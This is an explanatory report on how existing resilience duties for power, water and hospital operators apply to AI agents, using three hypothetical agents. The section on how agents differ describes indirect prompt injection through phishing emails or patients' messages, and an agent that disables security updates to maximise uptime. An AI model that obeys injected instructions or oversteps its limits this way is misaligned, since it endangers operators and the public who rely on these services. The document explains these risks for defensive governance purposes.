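# AI agents in energy, water and health operators: what existing resilience duties require

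## AI agents and the systems that run power, water and hospitals

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools, with little or no human input at each step. Power companies, water utilities and hospitals are starting to use agents for work that involves the services they must keep running. These organisations already have resilience duties, which are legal obligations to prevent, withstand, report or recover from disruption of the service. Few of the laws that impose these duties mention AI, but their requirements for access control, logging, recovery plans and qualified staff still apply when an organisation uses an agent. How hard these requirements are to meet depends on what equipment the agent can reach and what it is allowed to do there.

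Here, "operator" means the organisation that runs the service. The person at the controls is a control-room operator, a plant operator or, in a hospital, a clinician.

### Operational technology

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and ventilation. Its basic unit is the control loop, described in the 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller works out a command from that value and a set point, the target engineers have chosen, and sends it to an actuator, such as a valve or motor. The sensor then measures again, in a cycle that takes from milliseconds to minutes. People often cannot keep up with the faster loops. They supervise from screens, where they watch the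 process, change set points and take over by hand.

Larger systems connect the control loops. A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system collects readings from scattered sites, such as substations or pumping stations, and lets operators in a control room send commands back. A distributed control system does a similar job within one power station or treatment works.

OT resembles office IT, and much of it grew out of IT, but operators have to run it differently. Staff can restart an office computer that misbehaves, but restarting a controller may stop the process, so operators schedule OT outages days or weeks ahead. NIST puts the working life of an IT component at three to five years and that of an OT component at 10 to 15, sometimes longer. As a result, many OT devices run software that the vendor no longer supports, and some lack encryption, error logging or even passwords.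 Information security programmes typically put confidentiality first, while OT operators put safety first, then availability, with confidentiality last. For instance, NIST wants strict access control on OT but warns that it should not hamper the people working the machine.

Failures can also spread from one sector to another. In one of NIST's examples, the loss of a microwave radio network cuts off a transmission company's control room from its equipment. A large generating unit goes offline, the resulting imbalance spreads across the grid and causes a widespread blackout, and water treatment works lose power.

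### The Purdue model

Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, which an industry and university consortium developed in the 1990s. It arranges devices and networks in levels, from the physical process at the bottom to business systems at the top. The descriptions in the second column below follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies. The examples are typical equipment, not the layout of any real site.

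| Level | What sits there | Power grid | Water works | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Circuit breaker at a substation | Chlorine analyser and dosing pump | Pressure sensor and exhaust fan for an isolation room |
| 1 | Local controllers | Remote terminal unit that operates the breaker | Programmable controller that sets pump speed | Ventilation controller |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | SCADA screens in the control room | Plant operator's screen for disinfection | Building-management workstation |
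| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Database of past readings | Database of past readings | Maintenance system for all building plant |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Outage planning, email | Laboratory records, purchasing | Patient records, bed management, prescribing |

Operators can base firewall rules on the levels. NIST advises allowing connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a Level 4 computer cannot connect directly to anything at Levels 2, 1 or 0.

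CISA also says that predictive models typically run at Levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind most current agents, typically run at Levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the OT network. CISA mentions AI agents by name only at those two levels.

In practice, CISA warns, some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study of electricity transmission and distribution, describes three ways utilities acquire AI: building it, buying a tool that contains it, or installing field devices, such as smart meters, with AI inside. Smaller utilities mostly buy, and often lack the bargaining power to get a product changed. A system's Purdue level is also a poor guide to the consequences of what it does. A schedule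 written at Level 4 can cause a breaker to open at Level 0, and a hospital's prescribing system sits at the top of the hierarchy with the office software, even though it directly affects patient care.

### What makes software an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm regulator, IMDA, notes that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent as one or more generative AI models wrapped in software, known as scaffolding, that gives them tools for "discretionary actions". "Discretionary" here means that the software has some choice about what to do next.

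Five parts of an agent matter to an operator:

- The model, usually a large language model, produces the plan and picks each next step.
- The goal says what the agent should achieve, and it can be loose. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026 guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre and five partner agencies, gives the example "minimise downtime for this server".
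- Tools are the programs the model can call, such as a database search, an email account or a command to a device.
- Memory holds information from earlier steps or earlier sessions.
- Permissions fix which systems the tools can open, and whether they may only read there or also write.

Suppose a planner asks an agent to find a week for repairing a transmission line. The scaffolding sends the model the goal, a list of tools and whatever is in memory. The model outputs a request to search the maintenance calendar. If permissions allow it, the scaffolding runs the search and adds the result to the text it sends back to the model. The model then outputs a request for a load forecast. The first week it considers clashes with another repair, so the agent tries the week after and repeats the cycle until it has a date to propose, without following a sequence that a programmer wrote in advance.

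A fixed control loop has no such latitude because it applies the same rule to every reading, and a forecasting model has none either. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives control-room staff real-time recommendations, but the staff make the decisions. A chatbot can hold a wide-ranging conversation without changing anything outside it. A similar tool, aLLarMa, from the US power industry's research institute, EPRI (2026), answers plain-English questions about control-room alarms. It would become an agent if someone gave it a tool for editing work orders and let it decide when to use that tool. The underlying model would not need to change, so an operator can turn this kind of software into an agent by changing its settings.

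### Four degrees of authority

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels based on the user's role, which ranges from directing all the work to only observing. Its central argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so a very capable agent may have to consult its user before each action while a weak one may run unattended on a simple task. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, which depends largely on the agent's tools, so an agent that runs calculations in the background all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but little agency.

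For an operator it is more practical to fold the two together, because a resilience duty is mostly concerned with what can change the service and who stands in the way. That gives four degrees, shown here for chlorine dosing at a water works:

1. **Read only.** The agent can look at data and report on it, for example to explain why chlorine levels fell overnight.
2. **Recommend.** The agent proposes a new dose, and a plant operator enters it through the usual controls.
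3. **Act after approval.** The agent prepares the change and can carry it out only once a named person has accepted it.
4. **Act within limits.** The agent changes the dose without asking, inside bounds that engineers set beforehand, and must stop or ask outside them.

The largest step is from the second to the third. An agent that recommends has no write permission, so neither a fault in it nor an intruder who takes it over can move the pump directly. An agent that acts after approval has that permission, and only the approval step prevents its use. CISA makes a similar distinction between passive AI, whose recommendations can go through an operator's existing process for approving changes, and active AI, which directly influences control. With active AI, problems can escalate before anyone notices them.

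Labels from other schemes do not always match the categories used here. At the fourth level of Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user is an "approver", but the agent asks only in specified risky situations and otherwise proceeds, so it is acting within limits. An operator buying a product with "human approval" needs to find out whether the agent asks before every action or only in specified situations.

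One agent can have different degrees of autonomy for different actions, and Stewart and colleagues suggest setting the degree according to each action's consequences. They argue that customer energy reports can tolerate a good deal of automation, while autonomous protection of the grid may need fallback and manual modes. The scale's four degrees do not include action without limits, which the agencies behind the Australian-led guidance advise against. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

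### How agents differ from older automation

Older automation can also behave unexpectedly. Badly tuned control loops oscillate, and forecasting models lose accuracy as conditions move away from their training data. But operators have long experience of testing and containing conventional control systems, and some of the assumptions behind that practice don't hold for agents.

One difference between AI agents and simple controllers is repeatability. A simple controller with the same program, settings and readings gives the same command. CISA explains that engineers usually build some randomness into large language models, so the same input does not always produce the same response. ASD's ACSC adds that agents may act differently on prompts that look identical because the surrounding context or the environment has changed. A successful acceptance test is therefore weaker evidence for an agent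 than for a controller. It shows that the agent got the task right on that run, but engineers need many runs to estimate how often it will go wrong.

An agent's choice of actions is also open-ended. Engineers can list every command a valve controller can send, but not every sequence of actions available to an agent with twenty tools. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may chain tools in ways nobody anticipated. As an example of a goal gone wrong, it describes an agent that has to maximise uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. Even when an agent's permissions allow each step, the combination or timing of the steps may cause harm.

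A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, and it does not reliably distinguish between them. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in something the agent will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. ASD's ACSC describes malicious prompts in phishing emails that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The instruction might also be hidden in a contractor's repair request to a utility or a patient's message to a hospital. False readings fed to an ordinary controller are also dangerous, but they do not give the controller a new task.

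Finally, an agent's behavior may change even when the operator has changed nothing. NIST expects both the vendor and the user to test an OT software update thoroughly before it goes live. But many agents depend on a model that a vendor hosts and can replace, and with a new version the agent may use different tools or respond differently to the same instruction. IMDA lists limited visibility and control over third-party agents as a separate risk factor. NIST had not settled how to update agents safely as of January 2026, when it asked the public how this differs from patching traditional software. CISA notes that changes to the production process can also affect a model's performance, so keeping the same model does not fully solve the problem.

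### Three invented agents

The three agents below are hypothetical. Each reads some free text from outside the operator, so each is vulnerable to instructions hidden in that text.

| Agent | Can read | Can change | Can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage agent, at a transmission company | Repair requests, contractors' notes, crew calendars, load and weather forecasts, a copy of breaker positions | The outage calendar; drafts of switching steps | Supply to a region, if two lines are out together with no backup path; a crew's safety, if a wrong step makes their line live |
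| Dosing agent, at a water works | Flow, temperature, cloudiness and chlorine readings, laboratory results, suppliers' notices | The chlorine set point | Disinfection, if the dose is too low; the safety or taste of the water, if it is too high |
| Hospital agent | Patient records, ward notes, bed status, messages from patients and pharmacies | Bed assignments; renewals of routine prescriptions | Patient safety, through a wrong drug or a wrong bed; admissions, if beds stay blocked; confidentiality |

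The outage agent works at Level 4, on data that the control centre exports. It can enter an outage in the calendar only after a planner accepts the outage. It also drafts switching steps, the ordered list of breakers and switches to open, close or earth before a crew touches a line. A control-room operator checks the list and carries it out. The agent cannot operate a breaker, so a faulty draft can cause physical harm only if the operator acts on it. An operator who has already seen perhaps a few hundred correct drafts may check the next one less carefully.

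The dosing agent runs at Level 3 and sets one value at Level 2, the target chlorine concentration for the pump's controller. Engineers let it move that target between 0.8 and 1.4 milligrams per litre, by no more than 0.1 in any hour. Any change outside those limits needs a plant operator's approval. The agent can still do damage within them. A setting of 0.8 might be enough for clear, warm water but too little after a storm has brought in cold, cloudy water. If the chlorine analyser reads too high, the agent and the control loop beneath it will both act on the same false value.

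The hospital agent does not interact with OT, but its errors can affect patients more directly than those of the other agents. It assigns beds on its own within the wards' rules. It also renews a prescription without approval if the drug is on a list that clinicians drew up, the dose is unchanged and a clinician has reviewed the patient within the past year. Any other renewal needs a clinician's approval. Staff can usually reverse a bad bed assignment within the hour, unless an infectious patient has already spent the night in a shared bay. They can cancel a wrong renewal only before the patient takes the drug. If the agent stops working on a busy evening, ward staff have to find beds by telephone, using their most recent list of free beds.

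## The duties that already bind operators

An American hospital has to plan for the failure of its bed-assignment agent, because Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, pays only hospitals that keep an emergency plan. A water utility also has to write a plan, though it need not send it to anyone. A large transmission company faces much stricter rules, which specify details such as how often it must check for new security patches. All these rules apply to the service, or to the computers behind it, whatever software the operator runs.

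These duties differ most in how much they leave to the operator's judgement. Prescriptive rules specify the control, and often the deadline and the evidence an auditor will ask for. The main example is the North American grid standards, NERC CIP. Risk-based rules, such as the EU's NIS2 directive and the American HIPAA Security Rule for health data, require the operator to assess its own risks and take proportionate measures, which a regulator may later decide were too weak. US water law mostly requires planning, in the form of an assessment and an emergency plan, and sets no minimum level of protection.

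### Electricity in the United States

Congress made grid reliability standards mandatory in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded non-profit, drafts the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. NERC and six regional bodies audit companies for compliance. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) explains that, under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, NERC can enforce a standard subject to FERC's oversight, or FERC can do so itself. The standards cover the bulk power system, roughly the high-voltage lines, the larger power stations and the control centres that run them. They do not cover local distribution wires, which serve homes and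 fall under state regulation.

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the security part of this rulebook. Under CIP-002, each company sorts its computer systems by the harm they could do to the grid if they failed or someone misused them. High impact covers the control centres of the largest grid operators. Medium impact includes power stations of at least 1,500 megawatts and substations at 500 kilovolts or more. Everything else that meets the basic definition is low impact. High- and medium-impact systems are subject to detailed standards on matters including access, staff vetting, configuration changes and recovery. Nearly all the requirements for low-impact systems, which FERC says are the majority, are in a single standard, CIP-003.

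Under the basic definition, a device counts only if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm grid equipment within 15 minutes of when the device should have worked. Tom Alrich, who blogs about the CIP standards, relies on this limit in *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, a February 2026 post on Energy Central. Alrich points out that the standards contain nothing for or against AI, and argues that no agent should ever control a grid system, because nobody can fully audit a language model. But Alrich sees no CIP problem if the model only advises an authorised person, who then decides, since the advice itself has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes.

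That reading probably holds for the outage agent, because its calendar entries are for work weeks away. It looks less safe for a tool that control-room operators rely on minute by minute. The definition covers misuse as well as loss, and it has no exemption for devices that act only through a person. Companies already treat the alarm and monitoring systems in their main control centres as covered, although those systems only inform people. An assistant that filtered out a real alarm could cause harm well within the limit.

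FERC has been adding to the low-impact rules for several years. In March 2023 it approved CIP-003-9, which covers vendors' remote access, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023). That version came into force in April 2026. In March 2026 FERC approved the version that will eventually replace it, CIP-003-11, which will require companies to authenticate remote users, protect their passwords in transit and detect malicious traffic into or out of low-impact sites. These requirements are meant to address the risk of a coordinated attack on many small sites, whose combined effect could be far greater than the loss of any one.

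Two members of the public objected that CIP-003-11 was incomplete. Tammer Haddad argued that if companies must detect intruders but not respond to them, intruders can stay and move to other systems. Michael Ravnitzky wanted set response times and mandatory segmentation or an equivalent control. FERC approved the standard unchanged. It noted that low-impact sites must already have an incident response plan, and encouraged NERC to cover response times in future guidance. CIP-003-11 becomes binding after a transition period, so CIP-003-9 still applies in December 2026.

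Other rules are also changing. In March 2026, FERC approved a new definition of "control centre" in CIP-002-8, which may change how some companies rate their sites. NERC's *FERC Orders/Rules 2025* (2025) records that in June 2025 FERC approved CIP-015-1, a standard on monitoring traffic inside a company's protected networks, and ordered further revisions to it. Companies do not have to comply with CIP-015-1 until 2028.

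A separate family of NERC standards governs how people run the grid, regardless of a computer's impact rating. PER-003 requires companies to staff real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. TOP-001 requires a transmission operator to act to keep its area reliable, and to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. EOP-008 requires a plan for the loss of a control centre. IRO-017 covers the coordination of planned outages, which is the outage agent's whole job. These standards probably matter more than CIP for that agent, because even if the agent falls outside the 15-minute definition, as it may, the company must still coordinate its outages and put a certified person at the controls.

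The maximum penalty, at the 2025 inflation adjustment, is $1,584,648 per violation per day. Few cases come close to it. Companies report problems themselves more often than auditors find them, and most cases end with a correction and no fine. In the best-known CIP case, in 2019, NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations by companies it did not name. FERC cannot fine federal power agencies, following a 2014 ruling by a federal appeals court. Since 2020, NERC and FERC have withheld CIP violation cases from the public because they say the details could help attackers. This may well be sensible, but it keeps other companies from learning from published cases how auditors treat a new kind of software.

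### Water in the United States

The main federal duty on water utilities is section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act. It applies to community water systems, which serve residents year-round, if they supply more than 3,300 people. Each must assess its risks from natural hazards and malevolent acts. The assessment must cover, among other things, pipes, chemical storage and "electronic, computer, or other automated systems (including the security of such systems)". Within six months of completing it, the utility must write or update an emergency response plan that uses the findings. Smaller systems and sewage works have no such duty.

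Utilities repeat the exercise every five years. The second round is nearly over:

| People served | Risk assessment due | Emergency response plan due |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 31 March 2025 | 30 September 2025 |
| 50,000–99,999 | 31 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
| 3,301–49,999 | 30 June 2026 | End of December 2026 |

A big-city utility that installs an AI dosing agent in 2027 could therefore wait until 2030 before the law requires it to reassess its risks.

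The utility sends the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a certificate that it has done the work, and keeps the documents. The EPA does not approve them, though its inspectors can ask to see them, and a court can impose penalties of up to $71,545 a day at 2025 rates. In May 2024 the agency announced that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 had violated basic parts of section 1433, for example by leaving required sections out of their plans. Inspectors also found default passwords and logins that whole teams shared. Section 1433 prohibits neither. It requires a utility to consider such weaknesses and plan for their consequences, but sets no deadline for fixing them.

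Congress enacted section 1433 in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. It originally required utilities to assess their vulnerability to attack once and send the EPA a copy of the assessment. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 added natural hazards and the five-year cycle. It also replaced the copy with the certificate, so federal officials now see less of what utilities write.

In March 2023 the EPA tried to go further without new legislation, by issuing a memorandum that interpreted the existing regulations on "sanitary surveys" as covering the cybersecurity of OT. States carry out these periodic inspections of public water systems, normally every three years for community systems, and a utility must correct any significant deficiency that the surveyor finds. Under the EPA's interpretation, a surveyor who found a pump controller open to the internet could have ordered the utility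 to secure it.

Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two trade bodies, the American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association, joined them. The challengers argued that the memorandum was in effect a new rule, which the EPA should have put out for public comment. They also doubted that sanitary surveyors, who are trained in public health and engineering, could judge network security. The EPA maintained that it had only explained what its regulations already meant. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July 2023 and the EPA withdrew it that October, so the court never decided who was right. Whether the EPA could impose the same requirement through a full rulemaking remains an open question.

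The American Water Works Association has since backed a different approach, in which a body modelled on NERC would write cybersecurity standards for the EPA to approve. Representative Rick Crawford introduced a bill to create such a body in 2024 and again in 2025. Some states have set their own rules. New Jersey, for instance, requires all but its smallest water suppliers to have a cybersecurity programme.

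Besides section 1433, other federal rules require a utility to achieve specific results. If a works draws on a river or lake, the chlorine level in the water entering the pipes may not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. The annual average across the network may not exceed 4 milligrams per litre. The dosing agent's permitted range of 0.8 to 1.4 is well within these limits. But the works must also show that the chlorine stays in contact with the water long enough to kill germs, and the time needed rises as the water gets colder. The setting of 0.8 that was enough in summer might break this rule after a winter storm. The utility is responsible for the breach whether a plant operator, a controller or an agent chose the dose.

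### Hospitals in the United States

The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects electronic patient information. It binds health insurers, practically every hospital and clinic, and their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them. A vendor that hosts the hospital agent would normally be a business associate. Each organisation must analyse the risks to its data and adopt "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards. Some of the rule's specifications are compulsory, but for those labelled "addressable" an organisation may use an equivalent measure, or do without one, if it records a good reason.

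The rule covers the availability of patient data as well as its confidentiality, so a hospital needs a plan for working while its records are down. But the rule applies only to patient data, so it does not cover a ventilation controller that holds none, even if patients in an isolation room depend on the fan.

The Office for Civil Rights, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), investigates complaints and reported breaches. Its fines depend on how culpable the organisation was. In the worst cases, they can reach a little over $2 million a year for repeated violations of the same provision. Most cases that end in payment are settlements, which usually include a corrective action plan that the office supervises for two or three years.

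In January 2025 HHS published a proposal to make the HIPAA Security Rule much more specific. It would end most of the flexibility of the addressable category. According to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*, it would also require multi-factor authentication, more encryption, network maps and detailed incident and recovery plans. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reported that the department received nearly 5,000 comments.

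HHS had planned to finish its changes to the HIPAA Security Rule in May 2026. In July 2026 the government's regulatory agenda moved the projected date to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that these dates are only projections, and Clark Hill expects that HHS may revise or delay some of the provisions. In the meantime, the 2003 rule remains fully enforceable. A hospital that buys an agent in December 2026 has to justify its safeguards under that rule's flexible text, and would be wise to choose a product that could also meet the stricter proposed version.

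Since November 2017, Medicare has required participating hospitals to have an emergency plan based on an "all-hazards" risk assessment, which federal guidance says includes cyberattacks and equipment failures. Hospitals must review the plan every two years, train their staff and hold two exercises a year. They also need emergency power and a way to keep patients' records secure and available during an emergency. Either state inspectors or a private accreditor, such as the Joint Commission, checks that hospitals meet these requirements.

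A hospital that fails to meet these conditions faces expulsion from Medicare, not a scale of fines, and few hospitals could survive that financially. The hospital normally gets about 90 days to correct the fault, and nearly all do. The conditions don't cover how an agent should work, but a hospital that hands bed assignment to software has changed what it needs to plan for and rehearse.

### Laws that cover all three sectors

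The European Union sets resilience duties for power, water and hospitals in a single directive, NIS2, which was adopted in 2022 and also covers more than a dozen other sectors. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff or an annual turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. Article 21 requires them to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to the networks and information systems they use to operate or provide services. The measures must cover ten areas, including incident handling, backups, supply-chain security, staff training and access control. The article gives little detail on how strong each measure must be, which depends on the organisation's size, its exposure and the likely harm.

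Article 20 of NIS2 also makes managers responsible for security. An organisation's management body must approve the security measures, oversee them and take training, and its members can be liable if the organisation breaks Article 21. National law determines the form of that liability. Authorities can inspect "essential" entities, which include most large energy, water and health operators, without waiting for an incident. If such an operator ignores their orders, the authorities can have its chief executive temporarily barred from managing it. The maximum fine in each country must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Countries may exempt public authorities from fines, which can matter for publicly run hospitals and water services.

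NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, and many of these missed the October 2024 deadline. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states for not fully meeting it. Germany's law came into force only in December 2025, and some countries were still passing theirs in 2026. Because the details and start dates differ, an operator with sites in several countries has to check each national law. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the directive.

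The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a companion law to NIS2, covers hazards other than cyberattacks, such as floods, sabotage and dishonest insiders. It applies only to operators that a national government has identified as critical, and governments had until 17 July 2026 to do so. An operator's duties generally start ten months after its government notifies it, which could mean June 2027 for those identified close to the deadline. Operators must then maintain measures to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption. Each country sets its own penalties. Operators identified as critical also count as essential under NIS2, whatever their size.

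The United Kingdom still applies its Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which implemented the EU's first NIS directive. The EU has since replaced that directive with NIS2 (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The UK regulations bind energy, water and health operators above certain sizes, such as water companies that supply at least 200,000 people. The government's factsheet *Summary of the Bill*, updated in June 2026, describes the duty as risk-based. The systems it covers include patient records and staff scheduling software in hospitals, and pump controls and water-quality monitoring at water companies. The dosing agent and the hospital agent would both work inside systems of this kind. Twelve regulators supervise the regime, including Ofgem for electricity and the Drinking Water Inspectorate in England and Wales, and the maximum fine is £17 million.

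The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend these regulations to large data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and critical suppliers that a regulator designates. *Summary of the Bill* supports including these suppliers by citing a June 2024 attack on a company that ran blood tests for the National Health Service. The attack led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures, and contributed to a patient's death. A regulator could designate the vendor of an AI agent if enough hospitals came to depend on it. The bill would also tighten incident reporting and allow higher fines. Peers debated whether executives should be personally liable, as under NIS2, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*.

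The bill is not yet law, but it is close. It was introduced in November 2025 and passed the Commons in June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords will take up the Commons' response on 7 December. Even after the bill becomes law, the new duties on suppliers and on incident reporting will need further regulations before they apply.

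The government began to connect the bill with AI late in its passage. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised that the government would consider how to better protect essential services from emerging threats. A week later the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

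Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 falls between the risk-based and prescriptive approaches. It covers larger assets, such as water networks with at least 100,000 connections and certain hospitals with intensive care units. The operator must run a risk management programme that deals with cyber, personnel, supply-chain, physical and natural hazards. For cyber hazards, it must follow a recognised framework of its choice from a list that includes NIST's cybersecurity framework and the international standard ISO 27001. The board must approve an annual report to the regulator, usually the Department of Home Affairs. The civil penalties are well below the European maximums. Since a 2024 amendment, the regulator can order an operator to fix a seriously deficient programme.

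### How the three kinds of duty cope with new technology

| Regime | Who it binds | Kind of duty | Who checks | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP (US) | Bulk power companies, by impact tier | Prescriptive | NERC, regional bodies, FERC | About $1.58 million per violation per day |
| NERC operating standards (US) | Bulk power companies, by role | Prescriptive on staffing and tasks | As above | As above |
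| Section 1433 (US) | Water systems serving over 3,300 people | Planning | EPA, mostly through certificates | $71,545 a day |
| HIPAA Security Rule (US) | Hospitals, insurers, data contractors | Risk-based | Office for Civil Rights | Just over $2 million a year per provision |
| Medicare conditions (US) | Hospitals that Medicare pays | Planning, with exercises | State inspectors or accreditors | Loss of Medicare payments |
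| NIS2 (EU) | Medium and large operators | Risk-based, with ten set areas | National authorities | €10 million or 2% of turnover; managers liable |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive (EU) | Operators that governments identify | Risk-based | National authorities | Set by each country |
| NIS Regulations (UK) | Operators above size thresholds | Risk-based | Sector regulators | £17 million |
| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (Australia) | Larger assets | Risk-based, with a choice of framework | Mainly Home Affairs | Civil penalties; repair orders |

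Compliance with a prescriptive rule is easy to check. CIP-007 gives a company with medium- or high-impact systems 35 days between checks for new security patches, and an auditor can count the days. A company that wants to put an agent on such a system knows which requirements it will have to meet. But whether those requirements apply depends on how the standards define the systems they cover. If an agent falls just outside the 15-minute test, most of the CIP requirements do not apply to it, even though it may be only slightly less dangerous than one just inside.

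Prescriptive rules also take years to change. A NERC review team recommended the new low-impact controls in October 2022, NERC submitted a standard in December 2024 and FERC approved it in March 2026. Offices had used virtualisation, which lets one physical computer run several simulated ones, for some two decades when FERC approved 11 revised standards to accommodate it in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) acknowledges that the industry has changed faster than the standards have. Its near-term proposals concern multi-factor authentication, traffic over public networks and cloud services. None is specifically about AI, but the cloud work could matter a great deal, since many agents rely on a model that a vendor hosts.

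When a detailed rule does not fit the equipment, the regulator has to allow exceptions. The virtualisation standards require some controls only "per system capability", which would have let a company decide for itself that its system could not comply. FERC was concerned about this and told NERC to keep oversight of the alternatives that companies use. Companies are likely to make the same argument about agents. A company might truthfully say that its agent cannot produce a record that a standard requires, and the regulator would have to decide whether to allow an exception or bar the agent.

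Risk-based duties can cover new technology without being rewritten. The HIPAA rule is 23 years old, and it applied to the hospital agent from the moment the agent could open a patient's record. But these duties leave operators unsure whether they have done enough. A hospital may not learn that its safeguards were inadequate until the Office for Civil Rights investigates a breach, and two regulators can interpret the same wording differently. A 2020 review of the UK's regulations found that they were raising security standards but that sectors applied them inconsistently, according to *Summary of the Bill*. The bill would respond by letting ministers set common priorities for all the regulators. HHS's proposal for HIPAA would go further by replacing much of the judgement with specific controls.

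The best argument for planning duties is that small operators can carry them out. A town of 4,000 people may have two or three plant operators and no security staff, and complying with a rulebook like NERC CIP would take money and time away from treating water. Testing can also make a plan more useful. Medicare requires exercises and sends inspectors, so a hospital has a fair chance of discovering that its telephone list is out of date before an emergency. Section 1433 requires neither exercises nor outside review.

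A utility in Ohio that installs the dosing agent has to consider it in its next assessment and keep its water within the legal limits in the meantime, but no federal rule requires it to protect the agent's login. A utility in Hamburg that installs the same agent has to manage the agent's risks from the first day, including who can log in, and its managers may be personally liable if they neglect this. However, Article 21 does not specify whether a plant operator should approve each change of dose.

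## When a general duty amounts to a required control

NIS2 does not mention human approval, but the Hamburg utility may still need it if the risks of its dosing agent could not reasonably be managed without it. Claims that a law "effectively requires" some control usually rest on this kind of reasoning, and people who agree on what the duty is can still disagree about whether it requires that control. Tom Alrich makes the related point on Energy Central that utilities are not free to use AI wherever they like merely because the grid standards do not mention it.

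### Three grades of requirement

An express requirement is a control that a binding rule names. An implied requirement is a control that no rule names for this use, but the operator could not reasonably meet a binding duty without it. A recommended practice is a control that official guidance advises but no binding duty depends on.

The same control can have a different grade in different places. Take multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password:

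- It is an express requirement for people who connect remotely to medium- and high-impact grid systems, under the standard CIP-005.
- It is probably an implied requirement for a hospital whose staff can open patient records from any computer on the internet. The current HIPAA rule tells the hospital to verify who is seeking access, without naming a method. But criminals steal passwords all the time and a second factor is cheap, so the hospital would struggle to justify going without one.
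- It is a recommended practice for low-impact grid systems. NERC notes that the latest revisions to CIP-003 suggest it but do not make it enforceable.

Grades also change. According to *CIP Roadmap*, a NERC presentation (Buchanan, 2026), a team of industry volunteers began work in May 2026 on a proposal to require multi-factor authentication for remote access to low-impact systems. Even an express requirement may not apply to an agent. CIP-005 requires multi-factor authentication for remote access by a person, so if an agent connects by itself, the company has to work out from its other duties what protection the connection needs.

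### The inference, premise by premise

The argument for an implied requirement goes like this:

1. The duty covers the system in which the agent works.
2. The agent creates a foreseeable risk to what the duty protects.
3. No cheaper measure would meet the duty.
4. So the duty requires the control.

Whether a law covers an agent depends on the law's wording. HIPAA does not cover a ventilation controller that holds no patient data, and the outage agent may fall outside the 15-minute test in the grid standards. But an agent is not exempt just because it is a new kind of software. ASD's ACSC describes AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" that belong within existing security frameworks, and CISA wants operators to consider existing infrastructure regulations when they integrate AI.

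For a risk to be foreseeable, the operator only needs to be able to predict the kind of failure, not the exact one. Foreseeability is now hard to dispute for most of the obvious risks, because national agencies have published long lists of them. Attacks are also becoming more likely. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of 1 December, reports numerous US incidents in which attackers used AI agents against public bodies and critical infrastructure. The attackers' methods were not new, but the agents let them work faster and try more targets. A small utility therefore has less reason to expect that attackers will overlook a weak password on its agent.

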